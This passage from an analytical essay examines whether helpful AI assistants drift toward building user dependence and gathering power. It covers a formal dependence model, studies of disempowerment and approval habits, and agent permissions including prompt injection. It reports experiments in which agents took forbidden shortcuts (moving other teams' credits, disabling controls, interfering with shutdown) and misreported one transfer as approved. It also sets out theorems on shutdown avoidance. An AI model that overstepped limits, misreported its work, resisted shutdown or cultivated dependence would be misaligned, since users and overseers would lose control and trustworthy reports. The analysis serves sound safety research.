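Each further message affects only the part of the user's behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so it returns 0.19 × (1 − ε). This return falls to 0.1, the loss from sending the message, when ε reaches about 0.47. The assistant needs 64 such messages to raise ε from zero to that level. After that it gives its best answers forever. An auditor who examined it in round 100 would see only excellent answers, but the user would be following almost half of them without checking.

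The length of the relationship matters as much as the assistant's patience. If the user's reliance resets to zero after 15 rounds, the first dependence-building message can recover at most 0.097, which is less than it loses. With 16 rounds it recovers 0.102, which is enough for the best policy to start building dependence.

Oberman's formulas give these results for other discount factors, with everything else unchanged:

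| Discount factor γ | Reliance at which building stops | Messages needed from zero | Shortest session in which building pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Never starts | None | None |
| 0.92 | 0.13 | 14 | 26 rounds |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 | 16 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 | 12 rounds |

The values of c, η and α are illustrative, so the example doesn't establish 15 rounds as a safe length for a real conversation. It does show that the same assistant, trained towards the same reward, can behave differently in a short test and in a long deployment. Oberman concludes that a safety evaluation has to examine memory and the length of the relationship as well as the model.

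### What caps and resets can do

Oberman proves that a developer cannot limit the eventual loss by certifying at launch that users hardly rely on the assistant, because conversation with the assistant changes how much they rely on it. He compares two safeguards that keep operating after launch.

An *influence cap* keeps ε below a fixed level that the conversation can't raise. A firm could approximate one by having its staff decide four cases out of five before they see any advice, which would hold ε to about 0.2. With a cap, the user's guarantee falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)², with ε at the cap. In the case with two tasks, the loss in each round equals the cap. The general bound is much looser. Since the total value at stake is at most 1/(1 − γ), the bound is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ, which is 0.05 when γ is 0.95. Under a cap, the assistant still has a reason to build dependence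 up to the permitted level.

A *memory reset* returns ε to a starting value at regular intervals. Frequent enough resets remove the assistant's reason to build dependence, as in the 15-round sessions, but they don't limit influence within a session. A user may arrive already trusting the assistant, or the assistant may build rapport fast. With η at 0.1 instead of 0.01, an assistant that tried could raise a new user's ε from 0 to 0.77 by the fifteenth round.

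Neither safeguard undoes harm the user has already suffered. Oberman shows this with a world with a good state and a bad state that nobody can leave. An assistant keeps giving advice that leads to the bad state, and the user follows it with probability ε in each round. Even with ε capped at 0.05, she has only about an 8% chance of still being in the good state after 50 rounds. If Ruth gives up a cheap flat near her father on bad advice, limiting the assistant's influence afterwards won't get the flat back.

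Both safeguards also take away useful help. A cap limits good and bad advice alike, so it would hold back even warnings about repayment clauses. A reset removes the continuity that makes an assistant convenient, so Ruth would have to explain her income, her father and her deadline again every few days. Oberman adds that the people who enforce an institution's cap may use the assistant themselves, so the cap may not stay independent of its influence.

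### What the result says about helpfulness

This argument depends entirely on the extra approval that reliance brings. If α is 0, the threshold γ* rises to 1 (with no fading) and the assistant never builds dependence. In the two-task case, an assistant that served the user's own values would recommend the hard task or keep quiet. Like Carroll and colleagues' theorem, the result therefore supports the entanglement thesis for assistants that aim at approval, and a separabilist can answer that nobody should train assistants to aim at it.

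It doesn't show that the other readings avoid the problem, though. If an assistant's advice is usually better than what the user would do alone, she gains by following more of it. An assistant that cares only about her welfare would then have a reason to raise ε even without seeking approval. Oberman's model doesn't cover this case.

### Skill loss and users who think about the advice

The user in Oberman's model either obeys the advice or acts as if she had never heard it. Real people also reason from advice. Someone who hears "turn left here" may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman leaves this out, but shows that a user who can reason this way can guarantee at least as much as his model allows, so the model overstates her loss. The omission matters because rational persuasion works this way. If Ruth's assistant explains that one flat is cheaper because it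 has no lift, she can use that fact in her own plan.

Reliance in the model also grows with how engaging the messages are, regardless of how good they are, whereas real users may stop trusting an assistant after a few wrong answers. The model uses a single number for the user's reliance on every subject, although Ruth might trust her assistant about rents and ignore it about her father.

Skill loss, by contrast, suggests that the user loses more than the model counts, because Oberman's fixed baseline leaves out the ability she loses through disuse. A reset can bring her reliance on driving directions back to zero without restoring her ability to find the way, and a cap doesn't restore it either. Even perfectly honest directions from an assistant with no motive to cause this loss could have the same effect. The process may also reinforce itself, because following the advice becomes more sensible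 as her own choices get worse. She could therefore become dependent through a series of reasonable decisions.

People can lose a skill without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. It argues that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs the skill to see her situation accurately, to judge it by her own values or to act on them. Ruth could forget how to compare rents without much harm. Forgetting how to tell which considerations matter to her would be worse, because she would then have no independent way to judge whether the assistant was serving her well.

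### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Measuring ε in real use is hard because a chat log shows what someone asked but rarely what she did next. *Who's in Charge?* measures something related in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

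People's values are seldom clear from logs, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's *potential* to have one of these effects. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

For actions, a question like "should I send this now?" counts as mild. Handing over some significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of one's life is severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximately these rates:

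| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The study also rated dependence on the assistant for daily functioning, which was severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would still mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

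These rates don't show that reliance is rare. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so a user who asked one small question in a new chat every hour would look like a series of mild cases. Their filter for technical work would probably also have removed most conversations like those at Greenfields, where experts deferred to an agent on the analysis. However, the rates measure potential harm rather than actual harm. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The second group included people who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant and immediately regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice.

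Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for this kind of help. They wrote "what should I do?" or "write this for me", Claude complied, and they accepted the answer with little resistance. These conversations therefore mostly show users giving Claude influence, which doesn't support claim (c), that assistants seek it.

The trend is harder to interpret. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. Anthropic released new models shortly before the rise, but the increase was spread over several months. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to rate ordinary failures,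 so emotionally charged conversations may make up more of the sample.

### Asking for a verdict

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, followed the same people for longer. They looked at whether people use a language model as an oracle on personal questions, asking it for a judgment rather than for help reaching one. "Was my manager unfair to criticise me?" is an oracle request, while "What might shape whether the criticism was fair?" is not. Asking the model to make a decision or write a personal message also counts, but asking it to suggest options or edit a message does not.

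Fifty-two people donated chat histories containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among personal questions, the odds that a given person's message was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. Requests to interpret a situation and to make a decision both became more common, while requests for options became rarer. The number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year.

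As a share of all messages, however, oracle requests stayed flat, partly because people asked the model to write fewer personal messages for them. The share rose when Cheng and colleagues excluded writing requests. They also found no overall increase in a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The donors were regular users who had agreed to upload their histories, so they may not resemble other people. The models also improved greatly over those years, so asking them for more verdicts may be reasonable. The results fit the growth in Oberman's model, but they don't show that the assistants caused it or that anyone followed the verdicts.

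Donors tended to underestimate how often they asked for verdicts, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they intended to use the model less as an oracle. One wrote that asking for help to work things out alone had "never felt like an option". But 25 of the 52 thought they were using AI about the right amount, so it would be wrong to assume that people would reject all of this reliance if they knew about it.

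### Do users reward dependence?

Oberman's assistant builds dependence because doing so earns approval. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already given reason to worry about approval as a training goal. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to notice in average results.

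Those users were simulated, but ratings from real users have since shown a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably, so a developer who trained directly on these ratings would reward some of the worst cases.

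Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward instead of relying on raw ratings alone. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and kept the replies that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed how common disempowering replies were. So this training signal didn't push the assistant towards dependence as Williams and Carroll's did, but it didn't protect users from it either. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, was the most common way in which conversations risked distorting beliefs. Anthropic reports that it has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

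Oberman's model assumes that an assistant loses some approval today by building dependence. Two experiments raise the possibility that it loses none. Cheng and colleagues trained models to give fewer verdicts and asked 198 people to compare the new replies with the originals. People preferred the new reply 46% of the time. Asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the new one 53% of the time, which is not reliably different from an even split. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most objective advice.

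If c is 0, so is the threshold γ*. Even an assistant with very little patience would then build dependence in any session longer than one round. This would make the problem worse than in Oberman's example, where the assistant at least has to give up something.

This argument has a gap, because liking a reply doesn't necessarily make people more reliant. Cheng and colleagues checked this in the chat logs of a three-week trial with the same three kinds of assistant. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 4.4% of those to the balanced one and 5.5% of those to the challenging one. The challenging assistant contradicted people, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. The differences also didn't widen over the three weeks, which they would have done if sycophancy steadily built reliance.

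It is also uncertain whether reliance raises approval at all. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 3,500 people talked with AI systems for a month. Some of the systems had been adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. Over time people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. An assistant rewarded for ratings receives less and less reward from such a user, while one rewarded for return visits receives more. The size of α, and even its sign, may therefore depend on whether the provider measures ratings or return visits.

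### Wiping the assistant's memory leaves the user's habits

In Oberman's model, a reset returns the user's reliance to its starting level. In practice, a provider can wipe only the assistant's record of the user, who will still remember the assistant.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' main trial, participants discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with an assistant that kept no memory of earlier conversations. Those with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant still felt increasingly understood by it, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also more willing to act on its advice than users of the neutral assistant were, but this willingness didn't grow over the three weeks. The trial therefore shows growing rapport more clearly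 than growing reliance.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of memory by having 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. One group's model could draw on earlier sessions, another's had a profile from an intake survey, and a third's had neither. Repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. Personalisation had some effect on how people sought advice and what they disclosed, and five days may be too short to show the full effect of memory.

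A provider that deletes its assistant's memory every 15 rounds may therefore lose much of the convenience without getting the protection in Oberman's theorem. If Ruth's reliance carries over from one session to the next, deleting the memory doesn't remove the incentive to build that reliance. The provider could remove the incentive by training the assistant on each session separately, as long as nothing in the score predicts whether she will come back. Or it could try to restore her habit of checking. The assistant might occasionally ask her to choose between two flats before it gives its view, which would also show her and the assistant how well she still chooses without it.

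## Gathering context and access in order to act for the user

The assistant in Oberman's model can only talk, so it affects Ruth's life only through what she does after listening. An agent that acts for her can send the letter and pay the deposit itself. To do this, it needs a memory of what she wants, permission to use her accounts, a way to sign in, and approval to go ahead when she isn't watching. Each of these lets it help her more but also increases what it could do against her wishes.

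### What each kind of access adds

Suppose Ruth wants a flat held for her in the new city while she decides. An assistant with no access can search public listings and draft messages to landlords. Ruth has to explain her budget and dates, sign in to the rental sites, copy the messages across and pay the deposit, so she still does most of the work.

When an assistant remembers what a user has told it, she doesn't have to explain it again. If she mentioned last month that her father can't manage stairs, the assistant can leave out flats without a lift. It can also learn which arguments move her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all users respond to arguments about money and half to arguments about family, and that the right argument shifts a decision by 20 percentage points while the wrong one does nothing. An assistant talking to a new user picks the right argument half the time,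 so it shifts decisions by 10 points on average. One that remembers which kind works on her shifts them by 20. It could use that influence to make her take a repayment clause seriously or to talk her into a job. However, Akbulut and colleagues' trial suggests that memory may matter less than repeated contact, at least over five days.

Account permissions give the agent current information and the means to act on it. If the agent can read Ruth's mail, it can see her landlord's reply as soon as it arrives, and if it can also send mail, it can answer. But permissions can combine to give the agent more access than she meant to grant. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so an agent that can read her mail may be able to get into accounts she never connected.

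Stored credentials let the agent use sites that have no formal connection to it. A formal connection can be limited, for example to reading email but not sending it, whereas a password usually lets the agent do everything the user can do on the site. OpenAI warns that when users sign its ChatGPT agent into websites, it can access emails, files and account settings, and can share the files or change the settings. It also warns of prompt injection, in which outsiders plant text that the agent mistakes for instructions. Those outsiders can then use the agent's access for their own purposes.

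Standing approval lets the agent act without waiting for the user. A landlord may list a flat at nine and let it by noon, before Ruth comes out of a meeting. If she has told the agent that it may pay a deposit on any flat below a certain rent, she gets the flat, but she loses the chance to look at it first and say no.

Giving an agent more access doesn't increase its usefulness and its risk at the same rate. Reading the contract in Ruth's mail may help her decide more than everything else the agent does. If the agent already knows her budget, giving it her bank password improves its advice very little but greatly increases the harm it could do her. So even if useful agents need some access, the most useful agent doesn't necessarily need full access.

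### What personal agents on sale ask for

OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user chooses to connect. The user gives it goals and defines what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that dots learn what matters to the user and find ways to help before she asks. Its examples include watching for apartments within her budget and starting a refund request once she approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager.

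When a user connects an app for one task, information from it can also enter the assistant's memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* says that, if memory is on, some information from a user's Google apps may help personalise her answers. If Ruth connects Gmail so that the assistant can find one contract, the assistant may therefore still remember things from her mail after it has finished searching.

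The user can review, change and remove what ChatGPT remembers, and can see which sources shaped a reply. But telling ChatGPT not to mention something doesn't delete it. To remove it fully, she has to delete it everywhere it appears, including old chats, files and connected apps. A newer memory system also builds a picture of the user from her conversations without being told what to remember. Caswell reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that OpenAI admits the user can't see all of it. Ruth can therefore withdraw a permission more easily than she can remove what the agent learned while it had access.

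Standing authority can be very specific. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* describes tasks that start automatically when, for example, a new Gmail message arrives. Ruth could set one up to check each message from her future employer for a change to the deadline.

Meta's Muse offers a similar range of help. *Meta's new AI can read your emails, spend your money* (Lacsina) describes an agent that remembers details of the user's life, works in the background, sends emails, books trips and makes purchases. A user who doesn't want to give Muse her whole inbox can set up a separate email address for it and share only particular messages (Bell, 2026, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*).

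The provider may have its own uses for what an agent remembers. *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (Walsh, 2026), a hostile commentary, cites a *TIME* report that Muse's internal instructions have it analyse how to influence individuals. Muse could use such an analysis to motivate someone to exercise or to sell her something, so whether it serves the user depends largely on what Meta has Muse do with it.

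Agents that work on a user's computer may ask for even more access. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's description of a new Mac permission that lets an app read, change, delete and export all the user's data, browse websites as her and monitor everything she does. She can have an app ask each time it needs access, and can withdraw access later, though Apple warns that the app may then not work as expected.

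Some people who understand AI agents well refuse to give them personal data in exchange for their help. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but doesn't trust any agent on sale with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that outsiders might exploit an agent or that it might "go beyond the scope" of its instructions.

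### How approval turns into a habit

In all these cases the user *grants* the access by connecting an app or saving a password. Access can also *grow* gradually, when she approves so many requests that she stops considering them. And an agent can *take* access by using something that nobody gave it or that its instructions forbid.

The best evidence on drift comes from Claude Code, the coding agent that the analysts at Greenfields used. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with agents. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions or more did so in above 40%.

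Anthropic reads the gradual rise as a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that users adjusting the product to suit them as they get to know it may explain part of the rise. People who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may also stop using it, which would make the remaining experienced users more trusting on average. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is a reasonable way to supervise an agent if they do keep watching.

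Later figures suggest that many approvals involve little thought. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

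Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer might also approve 97% of them. To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But one would expect this decline within a session if approval becomes a habit.

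Anthropic responded by having software do the checking. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. A classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky ones, now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

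Auto mode also gives the provider's classifier most of the approval decisions that the user used to make, if only nominally. The classifier may well be better than the user at detecting a command that deletes a database. But it isn't designed to detect that she would have chosen a different measure of productivity, so it would probably have approved all four of the decisions at Greenfields that the coin flips settled.

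One action that the classifier blocked inside Anthropic is close to the definition of power-seeking. Someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account, which was far more than the task required. But the incident alone doesn't show whether Claude chose the role for the extra control or because it was the quickest way to make the records readable.

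### Seven tasks with a tempting shortcut

To learn why agents take access, researchers have to vary the reasons for taking it. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did this with simulated office work. Each agent had a computer terminal, documents that set out the rules, an official way to complete the task, and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade:

| Task | Shortcut |
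|---|---|
| Get a financial ledger through an audit | Move funds into a restricted reserve |
| Stop a cloud service from running out of budget | Use another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use an account with higher priority that belongs to someone else |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before cost controls end it | Disable the cost controls |
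| Finish an analysis before its machine is retired | Interfere with the machine's shutdown |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Keep hidden notes for future sessions |

The researchers ran each task under eight conditions with ten models, three times each, for 1,680 runs in total. They scored each run by checking the final state of the computer, such as whether credits had moved, not the model's own account of what it did. The instructions never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to find it.

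Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table breaks these down by condition, each of which had 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts follow from the differences and total they report.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
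| Rules worded vaguely | 14 |
| Task described as critical | 4 |
| Task described as critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Stressing the importance of the task made no difference. Agents seem to have responded to whether they needed the shortcut and hardly at all to how urgent the instructions sounded.

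The 86 cases include 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut. In the four conditions where the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open, agents took it in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3% of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each. The budget, rollout and retiring-machine tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases. All of these models have newer successors, so the differences between companies may have changed.

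### Useful and useless shortcuts

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts bears most directly on motive. The rules permitted the shortcut in both conditions, but agents used it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 points. If they liked control for its own sake, or used whatever tool they happened to find, they should have used the shortcut about equally often in both conditions.

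So these agents mostly took extra access because it served the task. Most of the cases don't clearly meet the definition of power-seeking, which requires choosing an action *because* it increases one's power. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm instrumental convergence, and they report no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. But the result is still awkward for a separabilist, because an agent whose only goal is to finish the task can still take another team's budget.

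The tasks were also short, which limits what the comparison can show. An agent that gathers access because it might be useful next month gains nothing by doing so in a simulation that ends within the hour.

An audit of the 86 cases, assisted by three language models, supported the conclusion that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant rule. In one budget run, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after using every approved measure, so it transferred them from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 met the same shortfall, reported that it needed finance's approval, and left the task unfinished. Some agents also misdescribed what they had done; Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called one unauthorised transfer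 "finance-approved".

With the official route open, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks, and 95.7% by the official route, so they rarely needed the shortcut. With that route blocked, they completed 12.0%. Whether GPT-5.5 was less helpful than GLM-5.1 depends on what the user wanted. If the rule about other teams' budgets was part of her request, GPT-5.5 did what she asked, and she can now get the approval herself.

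A smaller follow-up suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour with simple changes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent to report obstacles, stating the rule in the prompt, and giving the agent an accepted way to report that it was stuck. With the last change, 14 of the 18 runs ended with a report. Agents may break rules less often to finish a task if reporting that they are stuck also counts as finishing it.

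### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents have also overstepped outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a form it shouldn't have on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

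These incidents show that such behaviour also happens outside simulated offices, but they don't show how common it is or whether the models desire access. When Anthropic reviewed earlier and more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests, it found that the models never pursued anything other than the exercises they had been given, and that they sometimes tried to stop the task. An agent can overstep badly while doing exactly what someone asked, as in the budget task.

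Users of commercial products have complained of something similar. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports one case. A user can find it hard to tell whether a product took access without permission or used a permission that was broader than she realised, and she would probably object to both.

### Giving Ruth's agent only what it needs

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the computer security rule of *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* similarly advises users to enable only the apps needed for the current task, review permissions regularly, and avoid prompts like "Check my email and handle everything."

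Suppose Ruth's agent starts with all the access described so far. She can then reduce it one step at a time:

| Reduction | Help that Ruth loses |
|---|---|
| She approves each payment and outgoing message | Flats that go while she is in a meeting |
| The agent gets a card that covers one deposit, with no other right to pay | Very little |
| She states her income and budget, and it can't see her bank account | A warning if she has overestimated her savings |
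| She signs in to rental sites herself | Overnight searches on sites that require a login |
| It sees when she is busy, but not why | Advice on which appointments she could move |
| It sees only the messages that she forwards | Anything important that she overlooks |
| It deletes what it remembers once she has moved | Not having to explain herself next time |

Most of these reductions take away little of the help. The limited card removes nearly all of the financial danger and still covers the one deposit Ruth wanted to pay. If the card also expires on the day she has to answer the job offer, she doesn't have to remember to cancel it.

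Requiring Ruth's approval for everything has limited value, because the testers blocked few dangerous commands even early in a session. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention when they can judge what they are approving. Ruth will probably do better approving one plan that names the flat, the deposit and the moving date than clicking through fifteen separate steps.

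Narrow permissions also block the agent's route more often, and agents in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests took the most shortcuts when their route was blocked. In the budget task, the rules forbade the transfer but the transfer tool still worked. Under least privilege, the agent would not have had that tool. Ruth's agent should likewise be unable to pay a second deposit, not just instructed not to, and it should have an easy way to tell her that it is stuck. Even then, agents sometimes find ways around a technical limit, as Anthropic's October report shows.

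Ruth loses far more if the agent can't read her mailbox. If she forwards only the contract, the agent can find the repayment clause. It can't find the future colleague's warning about cuts unless she recognises that the message matters, and then she has little need for the agent to find it. Least privilege depends on somebody knowing in advance what a task requires, but some of the best help consists of finding something nobody knew to look for.

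The same difficulty affects all proactive agents. If OpenAI's dots are to find ways to help before the user asks, no particular task limits the access they need. Her medical records might show something that clashes with the moving date, and her father's messages might show that he would rather she stayed. Almost any permission could prove useful, so the rule doesn't set a clear point at which to stop. The entanglement thesis is strongest here, because narrowing the agent's access removes the service it offers.

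A designer can still separate what an agent sees from what it can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, and needn't let it grow automatically with the agent's capability. Ruth could have one agent that reads all her mail but can't send anything, browse the web or spend money. A second agent could hold the card for the deposit and see only the plan she has approved. She could still learn about the cuts, and neither agent could both read her private messages and pass them to a stranger. The first agent couldn't turn down the job for her, but it would still decide which of the forty messages she sees.

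## Does the aim of helping give an assistant reason to seek power?

The agents in the shortcut experiments mostly took extra access to finish their current task. Claim (b) of the entanglement thesis is broader, because it covers power the assistant doesn't need for its current task.

### The argument in four premises

1. The assistant pursues the user's goals over time, and not only within the present exchange.
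2. More resources, continued operation and more influence would serve most goals.
3. A capable assistant recognises this.
4. Nothing in the aim of helping outweighs it.

It follows that the assistant has reason to seek more power than the user gave it.

Ruth's move will take months. An assistant that intends to see it through would benefit from still running in the spring, having money for deposits, and having Ruth follow its advice. An assistant that can plan a move can presumably work this out, even if it has no liking for power.

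Premise 2 is the instrumental convergence thesis, which is older than AI assistants. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed what would help an agent pursue almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its thinking, and gaining better technology and more resources.

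Another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, applied the idea to a robot that fetches coffee in *Human Compatible* (2019). Nobody gives the robot a wish to survive, but "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized premise 2 mathematically by asking which actions are best under most reward functions.

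Suppose an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or stay on and settle permanently in one of two rooms. These three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, in some order. Shutdown is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four. The same holds for any three different numbers, because the agent can reach two of the three outcomes only by staying on.

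Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run and could settle in states other than shutdown. For any reward function, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises this to at least three-quarters for one small environment. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

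The theorems also need a measure of power. Turner and colleagues use the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from a given state s:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [best achievable total from s − reward in s]

The subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state gives. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two random draws.

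These results cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to trained systems, but they haven't proved this. They also conjecture that patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers anyone else. Keeping options open can also be welcome, as the theory suggests that most agents crossing a room would avoid immediately breaking a vase because doing so would leave them fewer options.

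### What counting goals leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad tests the theorems with a variation he calls Dreamland, where shutdown leads to ten states instead of one. The agent can move among these states but never leave them, and all it does there is count sheep. The small case above would then have twelve resting places, ten of them in Dreamland, so the best one would be in Dreamland for five-sixths of the orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would accept shutdown.

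If that is right, developers can remove the danger by adding pointless states. But if any sensible agent would treat the ten states as one, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would describe a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more rearrangements that favour crime, but neither makes him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of a helpful assistant's values describe assistants that would rather see Ruth homeless, but this doesn't make the helpful assistant more likely to want that.

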